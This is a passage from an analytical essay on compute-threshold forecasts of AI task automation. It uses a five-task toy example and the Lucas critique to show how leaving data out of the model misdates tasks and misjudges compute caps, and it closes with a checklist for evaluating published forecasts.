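The forecast puts full automation in year 4, but it happens in year 8. The forecast also puts B before E, but E is automated first. Only E's date is right, because compute determines when E is automated in both scenarios.

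B and D wait for data in both cases, so the extra compute doesn't help them. Their forecast dates are too early by the same factor that compute growth rose by. If compute growth had risen tenfold, the forecast date for D would be year 0.8, but D would still be automated in year 8.

When compute growth slows, the error goes the other way and the forecast is too late. At half an OOM a year, the thresholds put the automation of D in year 16, but it still happens in year 8.

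Nothing in the earlier record would warn the forecaster. Before compute growth changed, the thresholds gave every date correctly.

### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into a similar problem with their forecasting models in the 1970s. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) examined models with fixed coefficients estimated from past data. The models forecast the next few quarters well, and governments also used them to compare policies. Lucas argued that good short-term forecasts were no evidence that the policy comparisons were reliable.

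One of his examples concerns inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own product but can't tell at once whether a rise reflects higher demand for it or a general rise in prices, so they produce more whenever inflation is higher than they expected. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent, and inflation has averaged 2% for years. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. Data from many such years show a dependable trade-off, and a government might decide to run 4% inflation permanently to get the extra output. Sellers would then come to expect 4%, and output would return to trend.

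Lucas concluded that simulations with such models "can, in principle, provide no useful information as to the actual consequences" of different policies. He thought the problem mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting. He observed that forecasters kept adjusting their equations to fit recent errors. This improved the next forecast, but it is what one would expect if the coefficients were drifting. Updating a compute forecast every year with the latest training runs may likewise keep next year's forecast accurate without confirming that the thresholds are fixed.

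The comparison isn't exact, because the coefficients in Lucas's examples change when people change their behaviour, whereas in the five-task example each task's requirements stay the same and the error comes from an input the forecaster left out. But people would also respond to a change in compute policy. Developers facing a limit on compute would probably spend more on data and on algorithms that suit smaller runs, and their response would depend on whether they expected the limit to last. Lucas thought such responses could be predicted only when people understand the new rule, so a permanent, announced limit should be easier to model than a sudden pause of unknown length.

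### The case for keeping it

*GATE* acknowledges that effective compute is a simplification but defends it as a useful one. It argues that few variables predict AI progress as well as effective compute does, and that training recipes based on scaling laws have been hard to beat with new designs tested at smaller scales. AI companies also use effective compute in planning, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, relies on it.

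The stronger argument for keeping the threshold distribution is that nobody can estimate the alternative. GATE's curve has three parameters. The solver divides the range of tasks into 20 steps when it assigns AI labour to them. Giving each step its own minimum for compute and for data would take 40 numbers, and if the inputs substitute for one another, each step also needs an exchange rate between them. Erdil and colleagues say that the relationship between algorithms that cut costs and those that open up new abilities is too poorly understood to model the two separately. They consider a split between manual and cognitive tasks highly speculative without better measurements, and they admit that even the FLOP gap rests on weak evidence.

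In the five-task example, estimating D's data requirement improves the forecast only if the estimate is within a factor of ten. A forecaster who knows that D needs 4 OOMs of compute and ignores data puts D in year 4, four years too early. A data estimate ten times too low also gives year 4, and one ten times too high gives year 12, four years too late. Errors of that size are easy to make. In the peg experiments, reducing the clearance by one millimetre raised one fitted requirement more than a hundredfold.

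### The case against

A forecaster who leaves data out is still assuming a value for it. If the thresholds are the compute each task needs when data are plentiful, the forecaster is setting every data requirement to zero. That may be close enough for drafting contracts, but it is wrong for robot manipulation and can only make the forecast date too early, whereas a rough estimate of the data requirement could err in either direction. If the thresholds come from a path, the forecaster is assuming that data will keep growing in the same proportion to compute.

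The record of good predictions doesn't settle whether to keep the threshold distribution, because the models behind that record had inputs that grew together. It shows that the curve works along the path developers have taken, which the critics don't dispute.

Incentives may also change the order in which tasks are automated. Economists who study directed technical change find that the kind of technology firms develop depends on what is profitable, and *GATE* cites this literature as evidence that automation and the labour market affect each other. If developers buy training data first for the tasks with the highest wage bills, those tasks move up the order because they are expensive. *GATE* keeps the list of tasks fixed. If new kinds of work appear, 100% on the curve will no longer refer to the forecaster's original set of tasks.

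The argument about estimation seems right, but it only supports having few parameters, and adding one parameter helps a lot. Every error in the table above came from a change in the ratio of data growth to compute growth. A forecaster who can't measure 40 requirements can still state what the forecast assumes about that ratio.

### Near-term baselines, compute caps and long-range dates

The threshold distribution is worth keeping for a baseline forecast of the next two or three years. The proportions of inputs seldom change much in that time, and the forecaster knows the thresholds best for the tasks closest to automation. Suppose compute in the five-task example grows 25% faster than expected and data growth stays at 0.25. The thresholds still give the right dates for A, C and E. They put B 0.8 years too early and D 1.6 years too early, but neither task is automated before year 4. The main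 short-run risk is a new training method, as in 2024. If a given task sees roughly one important change every ten years, the chance of one within two years is about one in five.

The threshold distribution can mislead, however, about the effect of a cap on compute. GATE's developers list limits on large training runs among the policies that users can try in the model. Suppose a government wants to keep AI from doing task D, perhaps because it is dangerous, and its advisers have inferred a threshold of 8 OOMs from the current path. The government caps compute at 4 OOMs above today's level, which seems to leave a wide margin. But D needs only 4 OOMs of compute and was held up by a lack of data. Data collection continues under the cap, and D is automated in year 8, just as it would have been without the cap. The cap does work for E, which needs 5 OOMs of compute.

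The government needs to know the smallest amount of compute that would be enough with plentiful data and good algorithms. A path threshold can be much higher. If a pause stopped data collection and algorithmic research as well as compute growth, the path thresholds would remain usable because all three inputs would stay where they were. Few proposals would stop all three, so a forecaster should state which inputs keep growing.

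For a date decades away, such as full automation, the threshold distribution is weak even if tasks do fall on a single compute scale. GATE allows the requirement to range from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ FLOP, and at half an OOM a year, those 8 OOMs amount to 16 years of uncertainty. The model also caps software efficiency, by default at 10,000 times its 2025 level, and that cap is an estimate for the current deep-learning paradigm. Over several decades, data and compute could easily grow at very different rates, and the last few tasks, which decide the date, are the most likely to depend on something other than compute. A single curve can still serve as one scenario among several, but it shouldn't be the only source of the forecast's range.

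### Alternatives and what they cost

The smallest change is to publish several threshold distributions, one for each combination of training paradigm and data growth. Lucas made a similar proposal for economic models, to estimate how the coefficients depend on policy instead of treating them as constants. With steady growth, the thresholds depend only on the ratio of data growth to compute growth. When compute growth doubled to 2 OOMs a year and data growth stayed at 0.25, the ratio fell from a quarter to an eighth. The thresholds for a ratio of an eighth are the ones from the slowest data scenario, 1.6, 8, 4, 16 and 5 OOMs. Dividing them by 2 gives years 0.8, 4, 2, 8 and 2.5, which is exactly when the tasks are automated.

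The drawback is the number of curves, since three data rates and two paradigms already require six. Someone has to estimate each one, in most cases from judgement, because nobody has observed these paths. The method also handles only steady ratios, so a cap that starts in year 3 puts the inputs on a path that none of the published curves describes.

A forecaster can use a joint distribution of requirements to calculate automation dates for any path of the inputs. For each task, the forecaster draws compute, data and algorithm requirements together, with errors that tasks share. This distribution is hard to estimate because hardly any task has measured requirements for more than one input.

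Erdil offers an upper limit to start from. For any cognitive task that people can do, he argues, these should be enough together:

- $10^{15}$ FLOP per second to run the model;
- $10^{24}$ FLOP to train it;
- as much training data as a person meets in a lifetime;
- a learning algorithm smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit he bases on the size of the human genome.

In March 2025 he judged that developers could already meet every condition except the algorithm on most tasks. If he is right, a good enough algorithm would make very many tasks automatable at about the same time, and a curve that rises smoothly with compute would be the wrong shape. His list gives sufficient conditions, so AI could still do a task earlier by other means. The list also doesn't help predict the order in which tasks will be automated before the algorithm arrives.

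A forecaster can also skip requirements and extend a trend, such as the trend in benchmark scores or in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. This method needs the fewest assumptions about how AI works. Erdil thinks it is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with some competence, but that it fails for tasks that AI can't yet do. A table of AI's abilities that the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in 2016 doesn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

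Erdil makes the same objection to a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of tasks, by wages, that studies had found exposed to language models. He assumed that automation would be profitable for 23% of those and would cut their total cost by about 15%. Erdil considers this a fair estimate for a technology like today's language models but better. The estimate in effect assumes a threshold distribution that stops rising just past the present level.

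Extending a trend also has the problem that Lucas described. A line through past scores reflects how compute, data and algorithms changed in those years, and it has no input that a forecaster could change to represent a cap. This limitation is easy to see in a trend line, whereas a curve with compute on one axis seems to show the effect of a cap.

Trends are probably best for forecasting tasks that AI is already learning to do, conditional distributions for the next decade or so, and joint requirements for the tasks automated last, with wide ranges to reflect how little anyone has measured.

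### A checklist for published forecasts

1. Find out where the thresholds came from. They may be measured requirements, levels that someone worked out backwards from an expected date, or the spread of a forecaster's opinion. Only measured requirements have much claim to hold in every scenario.
2. Check the units. A threshold in 2020 effective FLOP is not comparable with a projection in 2025 effective FLOP until someone has converted one of them.
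3. Look for the assumption about data. If the forecast doesn't mention data, it assumes either that tasks need none or that data will keep pace with compute.
4. Compare the scenario with the history behind the thresholds. If compute grows much faster or slower in the scenario than it did in that history, and the other inputs don't change with it, expect errors of about the same proportion for the tasks that are waiting for something else.
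5. See whether the forecast keeps the spread across tasks apart from the forecaster's uncertainty. A transition time taken from an averaged curve is too long.
6. Ask whether any run lets tasks change places or lets a new training method arrive. If none does, the published range leaves out that uncertainty.
7. If the forecast names particular jobs, look for evidence about the requirements of those jobs. A curve that gives a good estimate of the share of work AI can do may still have the jobs in the wrong order.
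8. For a cap or a pause, look for a list of the inputs that keep growing, and for the least compute each task would need if those inputs became plentiful.
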